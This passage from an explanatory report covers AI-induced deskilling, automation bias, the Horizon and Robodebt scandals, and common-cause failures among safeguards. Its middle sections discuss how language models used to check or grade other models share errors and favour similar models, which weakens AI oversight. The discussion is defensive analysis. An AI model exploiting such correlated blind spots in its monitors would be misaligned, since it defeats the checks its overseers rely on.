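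Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. That would make it more of a habit than a lost skill. It would still matter in a control room, because an AI usually fails during regular use, when staff have not had months to readjust. An assessor should therefore test unaided performance during a period when staff regularly use the AI.

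The evidence remains limited, and Sánchez found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. Some training studies even report benefits. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later did better on their own, but they studied only six doctors. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching wounds while an AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They still did better than other trainees when they worked without it. However, that AI was teaching the task, whereas many workplace systems do the task themselves.

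### Learning with an AI's help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. The first may have exaggerated the harm, because it excluded more people who could not do fractions from the group without AI. The second fixed this with a test at the start, which left 585 people. About half of them then did 11 fraction problems with an AI assistant that would give them the answer if asked. The researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 71% of these, and the others solved 77%.

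The difference is small, but it appeared after a session of about 15 minutes and was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints, although the groups had scored about the same at the start. People chose how to use the AI, so the comparison does not prove that asking for answers caused the lower score.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI and some without. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. In a quiz afterwards, it averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to an account of the experiment by the AI company Anthropic. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails, which is a skill people need when they review code written by AI.

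Effects on skill differ with how people use the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain went mainly to people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they lost access to it. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback meant to make them think about what they handed over to the AI did about as well unaided as people who had never had the AI.

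The experiments by Liu and by Shen and Tamkin are too short to settle whether skills disappear for good, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out. They are better evidence about Bainbridge's second generation, who learn the job with the machine already in place. They also show why a manager should not judge trainees by what they produce with help. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scores with the AI systematically overestimated how well they could do alone soon afterwards.

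### How an AI's bias becomes the reviewer's

People who keep practising may still learn the wrong thing. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot showed this in experiments with 1,401 people, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. In one task, people saw 12 faces and judged whether they looked more happy or more sad on average. They answered "more sad" about 53% of the time, a slight bias. An AI that learned from their answers exaggerated the bias and answered "more sad" 65% of the time. New participants then did the task with this AI. On each trial they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and over time these first answers became more biased towards sadness.

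People who did the task with other people's answers instead of an AI's did not pick up the bias in this way. In another task, an accurate AI made people more accurate, so the influence can also be useful. Participants often underestimated how much the AI had affected them, so asking reviewers about its effect on them will not reveal much.

This complicates the advice to have reviewers decide first. A dispatcher's written estimate is independent of today's forecast, but two years of earlier forecasts may have shaped it. If the program's forecasts are regularly too low on cold days, an assessor should check whether the dispatchers' own estimates have also become too low on those days.

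An organisation creates a feedback loop when it trains the next version of its AI on its reviewers' decisions. In the invented example, operator D can train its program on actual demand, which does not depend on anyone's opinion. A bank that trains a model on its loan officers' past decisions is less protected from the loop, because those officers may have learned part of their judgement from the previous model.

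### From too much trust to too little

Automation bias also keeps reviewers from seeing the evidence that would correct it. When they let an error through and nobody notices, they count the output as another success and trust the system more. When an error too big to miss eventually occurs, they have had little practice telling good outputs from bad ones, so they cannot work out which to keep trusting, and some reject them all.

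Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey demonstrated this second reaction in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less willing to use it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* warns that doctors may go to either extreme.

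### Horizon and Robodebt

Institutions can trust a computer too much as well, and the people who contest its results then suffer. This happened in two public scandals, Horizon and Robodebt. Horizon was accounting software and Robodebt's central calculation was a division by 26, so neither involved modern AI.

The British Post Office introduced Horizon in its branches from 1999. If the software showed a shortfall, the subpostmaster who ran the branch usually had to make up the money. Some shortfalls came from faults in the software, but courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office had brought many of these cases itself. In the first volume of the official inquiry's report, published in July 2025, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams found that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors.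 Even so, he wrote, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, phoned the helpline 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He could not afford a lawyer, lost in the High Court in 2007 and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and the software's supplier, Fujitsu, held most of that evidence.

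Complete trust in Horizon's figures later gave way to complete distrust. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions without examining each case, and ministers accepted that this might clear some people who had stolen. It was probably the fairest option left, but it was necessary because nobody had separated reliable evidence from unreliable evidence while the cases were recent.

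Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave annual totals, so the scheme spread each total evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000, then lost her job, claimed benefits and correctly reported no income for the other 13. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

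Before Robodebt, government staff investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for records. The scheme largely removed this check and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". According to a 2021 Federal Court judgment, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

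Some recipients won their appeals. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings in a higher forum, where the outcome would have been public. It also kept averaging, so a successful appeal cleared only that person's debt, and others continued to receive the same demands.

### Who can really override the system

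In both scandals, people could object on paper. To find out whether an objection could change anything, an assessor can define agency as the power, time, information and standing to override a result. Standing means that others will take the objection seriously and will not punish the person for making it. An outsider can observe all four of these, in the last column for the invented operator A:

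| | Subpostmaster | Robodebt recipient | A's dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | The software had no button for disputing a shortfall | Could ask for a review | Can schedule extra reserve |
| Time | Had to settle up before the next accounting period | Had weeks to find old payslips | Has 55 minutes between the forecast and the deadline |
| Information | Could not see the data that Fujitsu held | Often did not know that the debt came from averaging | Sees 920 MW, but not the temperature behind it |
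| Standing | The Post Office took the computer's figure as proof | Had to disprove the debt | Must justify unused reserve, but can blame the supplier for a bad forecast |

A's dispatcher has the power and time to override the forecast but lacks the information and has only weak standing. If a shortage follows, the dispatcher may be held responsible because their name is on the schedule.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued in 2019 that the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on operators who had not realised that a valve was stuck open. The light on their panel showed only that the control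 system had sent the valve a signal to close.

Ahmed and colleagues describe a related danger in defence, moral outsourcing, in which people leave an ethical decision to an AI because it seems objective. An organisation can do both at once, with managers leaving the decision to the AI and the blame to the reviewer. Adding a human signature to an automated process makes this more likely unless the person who signs has all four parts of agency. (Whether a whole society could lose its influence over decisions in this way is a much larger claim.)

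### Skills that an organisation can give up

People have handed many skills over to machines without harm, and preserving them all would be wasteful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that people with AI are often more capable than people without it, and that research on earlier technologies is mostly evidence against a general loss of ability. An operator therefore has to choose which skills to protect.

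Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) of the bank Santander's AI lab offer a scoring method in *When Not to Automate*. One of its tests concerns tacit knowledge, the judgement that people gain from experience and cannot fully write down. Its score is:

0.4 × (1 − κ) + 0.3 × IR + 0.3 × CM

Here κ is how fully the knowledge can be written down, IR is how irreversible its loss would be and CM is how critical it is, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A role that scores 0.70 or more stays with a person. In the invented example, adding up a schedule by hand might have κ = 0.9, IR = 0.1 and CM = 0.3, which gives 0.16. Recognising an implausible forecast might have κ = 0.2, IR = 0.7 and CM = 0.9, which gives 0.80. The dispatchers should therefore keep practising how to recognise implausible forecasts, but could safely forget how to add up a schedule by hand.

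The formula is useful mainly because it makes people argue about the inputs. The lab chose the weights itself, and the threshold looks high. One of the lab's examples, a senior role with high-impact errors and a lot of expert judgement, scores only about 0.56, so the bank could automate it under this test. The method also assumes that the score rises by 0.03 a year as knowledge fades. After five years the same role would score 0.71 and the method would recommend preserving it, but the people with the knowledge might have left by then.

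A simpler approach is to ask who still needs the skill. If nobody needs it to check the AI or to keep the service running when the AI fails, the organisation can accept its loss. Otherwise, the organisation has to know how long relearning takes and who could still teach the skill.

### Measures to track

Unaided performance is the most direct measure of skill. The four invented operators can measure it with little extra work by keeping the estimates that dispatchers write down before they open the program and comparing them with actual demand. If a dispatcher's average error grows from 45 MW in one year to 70 MW two years later, and the weather has been no harder to predict, the dispatcher is probably losing skill. Measuring skill by rarer outcomes takes far more data. The Polish study had 1,443 examinations, and its confidence interval for the drop still ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so a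 hospital cannot judge one doctor on a few dozen cases. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people's confidence in their ability to solve and check problems as they used AI more, but self-assessment cannot replace measures of performance, because confidence can rise or fall while skill stays the same.

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, means little unless the operator also records whether the overrides were right. The following invented figures cover three periods with 1,000 forecasts each, and 40 of the forecasts in each period are seriously wrong:

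| Period | Overrides | Overrides that were right | Wrong forecasts that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year with the AI | 30 | 24 (80%) | 16 |
| After two quiet years | 10 | 9 (90%) | 31 |
| After the January shortage | 300 | 38 (13%) | 2 |

A manager who tracked only the share of correct overrides would think the dispatchers had improved during the quiet years, when in fact they had stopped objecting to all but the most obvious errors. After the shortage they catch nearly every wrong forecast, but they also reject 262 good ones. If each rejection adds $4,000 of unnecessary reserve, as in the earlier example, their distrust costs about $1 million. The operator needs both of the last two columns to detect too much trust and too little.

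Successful appeals measure whether people outside the organisation can correct it. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, receives 50 appeals and loses 40 of them. Losing 80% of appeals suggests that many people who never appealed also had good cases, even though an appeal rate of 0.5% looks excellent. The agency can't tell how many from the appeals alone, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but it can find out by rechecking a random sample of uncontested decisions. It should also record what it changed after each appeal it lost, and whether it looked for other people with the same problem. In Robodebt, that record would have shown repeated losses and no change to the calculation.

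The operator measures the time it takes to resume manual work by withdrawing the AI in a drill and timing the shift until it produces an acceptable result. The drill should use whoever is on duty, including the newest recruits, and the operator should report the slowest time as well as the average. At A, the dispatcher has 55 minutes between the forecast and the scheduling deadline. If a shift needs 40 minutes in the first year and 75 in the third, A can no longer prepare a schedule by hand in time, even though its emergency plan still lists manual scheduling.

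## Testing whether separate safeguards can fail together

If A's dispatchers can no longer prepare a schedule by hand in time, A has lost one of its safeguards against a bad forecast. How much that matters depends on whether the other safeguards fail on the same days. Organisations tend only to count their safeguards, but several can fail at once because of something they share, which is called a common-cause failure.

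Parts of a system can fail together because they share a cause or because a failure spreads from one to another. To tell the two apart, an assessor can ask whether the parts would still have failed together if nothing had connected them. On the invented January evening, the weather service's mistake reached all four forecasts separately, so cutting every connection between the regions would have left all four just as wrong. But the failure spread to the telephone sites, which lost power because the operators had cut off their districts. A separate power supply would have protected them.

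### The beta-factor model

Karl Fleming developed the beta-factor model in the 1970s for the safety systems of nuclear reactors. It divides each safeguard's misses into a share β that has a common cause and a share 1 − β that is independent. If each of n safeguards misses a fraction Q of faults, the fraction that all of them miss is approximately:

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of faults, and β is the share of each one's misses that have a common cause. If the safeguards are independent, β is 0 and 0.1³ = 0.1% of faults get past all three. If β is 50%, the figure is 0.05 + 0.05³, or about 5%, which is fifty times as many. Nearly all of these misses come from the common cause, which more safeguards of the same kind would not remove. Adding seven would still let 5% through, whereas reducing β from 50% to 10% would lower the figure to 1.1%.

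The formula assumes that a common cause defeats every safeguard, but in practice it may defeat only some of them. In the invented example, suppose each operator's forecast is seriously too low on 40 days in 1,000. If the forecasts were independent, all four would be too low on the same day about once in 1,000 years. But they have these causes in common:

| Cause | Days in 1,000 | Whose forecast is too low |
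|---|---|---|
| Wrong temperatures from the weather service | 20 | A, B, C and D |
| A fault in the supplier's program | 15 | A, B and C |
| A local fault at A, B or C | 5 at each | That operator's |
| A fault in D's program | 20 | D |

All four forecasts are too low on at least 20 days in 1,000, or about seven days a year. If B switched forecast suppliers, that number would stay the same, because B's new program would still use the same temperatures. If D bought equally good temperatures from an unrelated service, all four would be too low together on about 35 × 0.04 = 1.4 days in 1,000, or once every two years. On an evening like the one in January, D would then have its whole 60 MW to lend, exactly enough to cover the 20 MW that A, B and C each lack.

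### When a more accurate shared algorithm makes a group worse

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can do harm even when nothing malfunctions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own interviewers or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

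They proved that, under two conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the interviewers and that both firms will adopt, even though the two firms together would hire better people without it. The first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate is still better on average than its second. The second is that a firm choosing second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind.

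An invented example with two good applicants and one bad one shows how this happens. A firm's interviewers rank the bad applicant first 10% of the time, second 30% and last 60%. The algorithm is more accurate, ranking the bad applicant first 2% of the time, second 32% and last 66%.

- If both firms use interviewers, the firm that chooses first hires the bad applicant 10% of the time. Otherwise one good and one bad applicant remain, and the second firm's interviewers prefer the bad one 25% of the time (the 10%, plus half of the 30%). So one of the firms hires the bad applicant 10% + 90% × 25% = 32.5% of the time.
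- If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices, which include the bad applicant 2% + 32% = 34% of the time.

Neither firm gains by going back to its interviewers while the other keeps the algorithm. It would hire the bad applicant 10% of the time when choosing first and 98% × 25% = 24.5% of the time when choosing second, an average of 17.25%. If it keeps the algorithm, its average is 17%. As in Braess's road network, each firm chooses sensibly but the group does worse, because it loses the second, independent look at the applicants who are left.

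The loss is usually small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the two firms' hires are worth about 4% less in total. In another, each of three firms gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The loss disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the interviewers, and under one standard model of ranking errors it never occurs. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. For an assessor, the theorem is mainly a reason not to infer from one organisation's good results that a whole sector should use the same algorithm.

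### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies may not be separate safeguards, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree on most questions because they are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. The pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

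This chance level is probably too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and two independent experts might choose the same one. But shared mistakes are still a problem for anyone who relies on one model to catch the other's, even if tempting answers explain them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, remove chance agreement with a formula:

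similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% of the questions and both would choose the same wrong answer on another 0.3%, so chance agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) = 0.52. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives every option.

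Both papers found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies developed them. Goel and colleagues saw this across 130 models, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment where newer models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and a model with openly available weights was only 0.07. A second leading model from another company may therefore add less independence than a weaker model of a different kind, although the weaker model will miss more by itself.

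Forecasts seem to have the same problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research, but those figures come from different questions. Even independent forecasters' errors would be somewhat correlated, because an event that nobody could have predicted makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

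Safeguards can fail together less often even as common errors make up a larger share of their misses. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets for expert services, assumes that progress in AI removes individual errors faster than common ones. For example, each safeguard's misses might fall from 10% to 4% of faults, while the misses common to all the safeguards fall from 5% to 3%. The common share would then rise from half to three quarters, even though fewer faults would get past every safeguard. An organisation would be safer than before, but still much less safe than it would estimate by multiplying the miss rates.

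### Why comparing safeguards in pairs is not enough

Correlations between pairs of safeguards cannot show how often all the safeguards fail together. For example, suppose three safeguards each miss 100 of 1,000 faults, and any two of them have 50 misses in common. If all three miss the same 50 faults, the joint failure rate is 5%. If each pair instead shares a separate set of 50, no fault gets past all three, and the joint failure rate is 0%. The individual miss rates and the correlations are the same in both cases.

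Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this in general and then counts joint failures directly. The study tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0 to 8.1%). A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations between their errors predicted 2.1%. The best single model got 16.4% of the problems wrong, so nearly a third of its errors were on problems that every other model also missed.

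The format of the questions strongly affected how often all the models failed together. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, the models never all failed the same question, probably because with so many models at least one will guess correctly. When 79 of the questions required written answers, all the models failed on 10 of them. An assessor should therefore test safeguards in the format in which they will be used. Chen's results are based on few joint failures, and his 67 models include many small ones that nobody would choose as a safeguard.

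### When one model checks another

Suppose one model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 100 wrong. A second model, also right 90% of the time, answers the same questions and approves every answer that matches its own. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model gets 10 of those 100 questions wrong and approves about 3 wrong answers. But suppose the same questions tend to mislead both models, and the second gets 50 of the 100 wrong. If it picks the same wrong answer as the first on 60% of those 50, the average rate that Kim, Garg and colleagues measured, it approves 30 wrong answers. Testing the second model alone would show 90% accuracy in both cases.

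Models that grade other models also favour those that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. They found that models got higher grades when their mistakes were similar to the grader's, even after adjusting for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

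A vote among several models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested panels of three models on medical questions and found that many of the panels' high-risk errors were unanimous.

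The legal test also suggests a better use for the extra models, which is to flag answers for a person to check. The best model got 9.5% of the questions wrong, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of them. If an organisation used the best model's answers and sent every question on which the models disagreed to a person, it would flag at least 7.9 of those 9.5 percentage points, or 83% of the wrong answers. However, the 15 models will also disagree on many questions that the best model got right, so the person might have to review most of the questions.

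### Shared suppliers and herding in finance

Few suppliers provide AI to financial firms. Firms also herd, meaning they take the same positions or sell at the same time. Even separate models can cause herding if they react alike to the same prices. In the 2010 flash crash, firms' separate safeguards reacted this way and paused trading together.

A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that the supply of AI to UK financial firms was concentrated. It found that 75% of firms already used AI, and that outside companies had supplied about a third of the applications. The top three providers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers (up from 18% two years earlier) and 33% of the data providers. These percentages are based on how often firms named a provider, so they don't measure how much money or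 how many decisions depend on it.

Herding by AI models is still mostly hypothetical. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned of what could happen if firms used more advanced AI in lending and trading decisions. A weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and lend too cheaply, and AI trading programs might take similar positions and make a market shock worse. In the 2024 survey, only 2% of AI applications made decisions fully autonomously.

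The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the major economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI, with gaps in their data and no agreed definitions. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the British authorities for waiting to see what would happen and called for AI-specific stress tests. Such a test could run many firms' models through the same simulated market shock and compare what they would sell, which would begin to measure a risk that is so far only a scenario.

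### What people add

A person can be a valuable safeguard even if they miss more faults than a model does. Suppose two AI checks each miss 10% of faults, and half of those misses have a common cause. About 5.3% of faults would then get past both. Adding a third AI check of the same kind would reduce this only to 5.0%, while instead adding a person who misses 40% of all faults, but independently of the AI, would reduce it to 2.1%.

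In *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) review research on groups made up of people, AI agents or both. In one experiment they cite, people and AI took turns at creative work over many rounds. The ideas in AI-only groups were more varied at first but became more uniform, while mixed groups kept their variety longest. In another experiment, mixed groups diagnosed written medical cases more accurately than people or AI alone. They say such gains depend on people and AI making different errors, and on people trusting the AI neither too much nor too little.

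Most of this evidence comes from small, short studies, and Hemmatian and colleagues call their recommendations "design hypotheses". Variety in creative work is also weak evidence of whether a dispatcher will spot a bad forecast. People who work with an AI can absorb its biases, so their errors may not stay independent of the AI's. If the person in the calculation misses 80% of the faults that the AI checks miss, 4.2% of faults get past both, and the person adds little protection.

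### The case for sharing

Standardisation has advantages. If four operators use one program, a failure at any of them helps to test it, and one repair fixes it for all four. Four separate programs need four teams, each of which sees a quarter of the failures. But a faulty repair to a shared program can reach every operator as fast as a good one. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, acknowledge that reusing an expensive model for many purposes is efficient, but warn that a minor defect in it can then affect every use.

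The beta-factor model shows when one shared safeguard is safer than several separate ones. If three separate safeguards each miss 10% of faults, and half of those misses have a common cause, together they let 5% of faults through. A shared safeguard that misses 3% because it has been tested more would be safer. If the three failed independently, they would let through only 0.1% and would be the safer choice.

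Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that an organisation can combine many algorithms into one and share it, and that this can perform at least as well as using them separately. This answers the complaint that monoculture wastes information, but everyone would still depend on whoever runs the combined system.

Whether sharing a model is good can also depend on whose interests count. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a job market using real CVs. When 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. But in a version with a limited number of jobs, applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model. The firms did best when they all used the latest models,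 because the models' accuracy outweighed the harm from their similar mistakes.

### A test for shared causes

The assessor starts by listing every safeguard against one particular failure and what each relies on. In the invented example, A has three safeguards against a forecast that is too low:

| | Warning light | Second forecast | Dispatcher's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's program | A rival's program, built on the same base model | None |
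| Data | The weather service | The weather service | A thermometer outside the window |
| Cloud provider | Provider X | Provider X | None |
| Training of the reviewer | The supplier's course | The supplier's course | The supplier's course, and two years of its forecasts |

The first two safeguards share everything, although A pays two companies for them. The last row, which is the easiest to overlook, shows that the same dispatcher has to act on all three safeguards and learned from the supplier which forecasts look normal.

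The second step is to measure joint misses, the faults that get past every safeguard. In a simulator, the assessor gives the same 300 faults to each safeguard separately and counts the joint misses. If each of the three safeguards misses 30 faults, 300 × 0.1³ = 0.3 joint misses would be expected if they failed independently. If the count is 9, the joint miss rate is 3%, and joint misses make up 30% of each safeguard's misses. The result depends on which faults the assessor plants, so the report should give a separate figure for each type, such as wrong temperatures, program faults and cloud failures.

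If a test of 300 faults produces no joint misses, the true rate of joint misses could still be as high as 1%. This follows from a common rule of thumb that when nothing goes wrong in n trials, the true rate could be as high as 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the assessor would need about 3,000 faults without a joint miss. Few organisations can ask dispatchers to review that many, so the assessor has to rely heavily on the table of shared parts.

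If the safeguards miss the same faults, the assessor needs to know whether they are near-copies of one another or none of them can detect those faults. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) distinguishes these explanations by adding models one at a time, each time choosing the one that solves the most new cases. If the extra models solve few new cases and mostly agree with one another, they are redundant, and A should replace one with something different. If they solve few new cases but often disagree, the fault is one that none of them can detect, and A needs another kind of evidence, such as a thermometer reading.

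Finally, the assessor changes one shared part at a time in the simulator. The assessor freezes the weather feed to see which safeguards go wrong together, and disconnects provider X to see which stop working. To test the training, the assessor gives the same faults to dispatchers who learned the job without the supplier's program. If they catch faulty forecasts that A's dispatchers accept, A should stop counting its dispatchers as an independent check on those faults.

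## Tracing how a failure spreads between connected systems

A failure can also spread because one part of a system depends on another, as the telephone sites in the invented example depend on electricity. After checking for shared causes, the assessor has to trace the connections that could spread a failure and estimate how far it would get.

### Four kinds of interdependence

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly distinguished four kinds of connection between infrastructures in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001). Two infrastructures are interdependent if each depends on the other. The definitions below and the examples without AI follow the excerpts in a Penn State World Campus course.

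| Kind | What connects them | Example without AI | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | A material product | A power station burns coal that a railway delivers | A data centre runs AI models on electricity from the grid |
| Cyber | Information | A railway uses computers to manage its railcars | A dispatcher schedules power stations from an AI forecast |
| Geographic | A shared location | A power line and a fibre-optic cable cross the same bridge | A hospital's AI and its backup run in two buildings on one flood plain |
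| Logical | Anything else, usually human decisions | Cheap petrol leads holidaymakers to crowd the roads | A cheap night tariff leads AI schedulers at many firms to start large computing jobs at once |

Geographic dependency is a disputed category. Fraunhofer's *Geographical Dependency* mentions a model that leaves it out, because a fire on the bridge is a common-cause failure. This seems right, since the power line does not need the cable to work. An assessor can record shared locations with the other common causes, as long as the assessment includes them somewhere.

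Assessors are most likely to miss logical dependencies. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that analysts put them in a catch-all category of "human factors" and rarely include them. In the invented example, A's neighbours had less to fall back on after A cut its reserve, although no cable or power line changed.

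Data centres depend on the grid for electricity, and the grid depends on large customers not to start or stop drawing power without warning. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in the eastern United States made the voltage dip six times in 82 seconds. Data centres using about 1,500 megawatts switched to their own backup power, according to a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability. Each was protecting its equipment, much as trading firms had protected themselves in the flash crash, but together they left the grid with too much power, and its operators had to bring the voltage down. These data centres did all kinds of computing, not only AI. Schön and colleagues cite a McKinsey estimate that demand from data centres worldwide could grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030, with AI accounting for around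 70% of capacity.

A loop can also involve a third infrastructure. Kolt and colleagues give the example of an AI that controls the water supply for cooling data centres, including those that run AI. If the AI fails, the data centres may overheat, and the AI then cannot restart until someone restores the water by hand.

### How many failures follow the first

The simplest model of a cascade leaves out the connections and counts how many further failures each failure causes. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) describes this model for power grids. The first failure causes a random number of others, each of which independently causes a random number more. The cascade ends when a generation of failures causes no others.

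Let R be the average number of failures that each failure causes directly. A single failure leads on average to R failures in the next generation, R² in the one after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total is 2 at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 20 at R = 0.95. A small increase can therefore double the damage if R is already high. If R is above 1, the cascade may never die out in the model, although a real one would stop once there was nothing left that could fail.

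The number of failures that follow an initial one also varies widely around the average. If the number each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption, then at R = 0.9 about 41% of initial failures cause no others, while a few lead to dozens. An organisation could see only small incidents for years and conclude that its systems contain failures well.

Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, measured R for a large North American utility, using 14 years of records that included 10,942 automatic power line outages. They assigned outages less than an hour apart to the same cascade, and within a cascade they started a new generation after any gap of more than a minute. R was the number of outages after the first generation divided by the total number of outages, which came to 0.28. There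 were therefore about 1.4 outages in total for each initial one. Of the 6,687 cascades, 84% stopped at the first generation.

R was 0.55 in cascades with at least one weather-related outage, compared with 0.13 in the rest. The 0.55 probably overstates how much failures cause one another, because the method counts any outage within the hour as a consequence of the earlier ones, and a storm can bring down two lines independently. A long cascade also has more chances to include a weather-related outage. The 0.55 may still be a fair guide to how many lines a utility loses in a storm.

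Connecting two systems can raise R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, even if neither system changes. Suppose a power grid and a telephone network each have an R of 0.5. While they are separate, one failure in either leads to an expected total of 2 failures, including the first. If each failure also causes an average of 0.4 failures in the other system, R rises to 0.9 and the expected total to 10, but an assessor who examined either system alone would still measure 0.5. Qi and colleagues found the same effect in simulated blackouts on a standard test grid. When they tracked lost lines, lost customers and isolated parts of the grid together, the system appeared closer to the point where cascades no longer die out than when they tracked only one of these.

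### When the survivors take on the load

A branching process model takes R as an input, whereas a load model calculates the spread from how much spare capacity each part has. Suppose three power lines each carry 60 MW and have a capacity of 80 MW, a third more than their load. If one fails, the other two have to carry 90 MW each, so they fail as well. With a capacity of 90 MW each, they would have held.

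Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, apply this to networks with thousands of nodes, such as power stations or internet routers:

1. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them.
2. A node's load L is the number of shortest paths that pass through it, and its capacity is (1 + α) × L, where α is the spare share.
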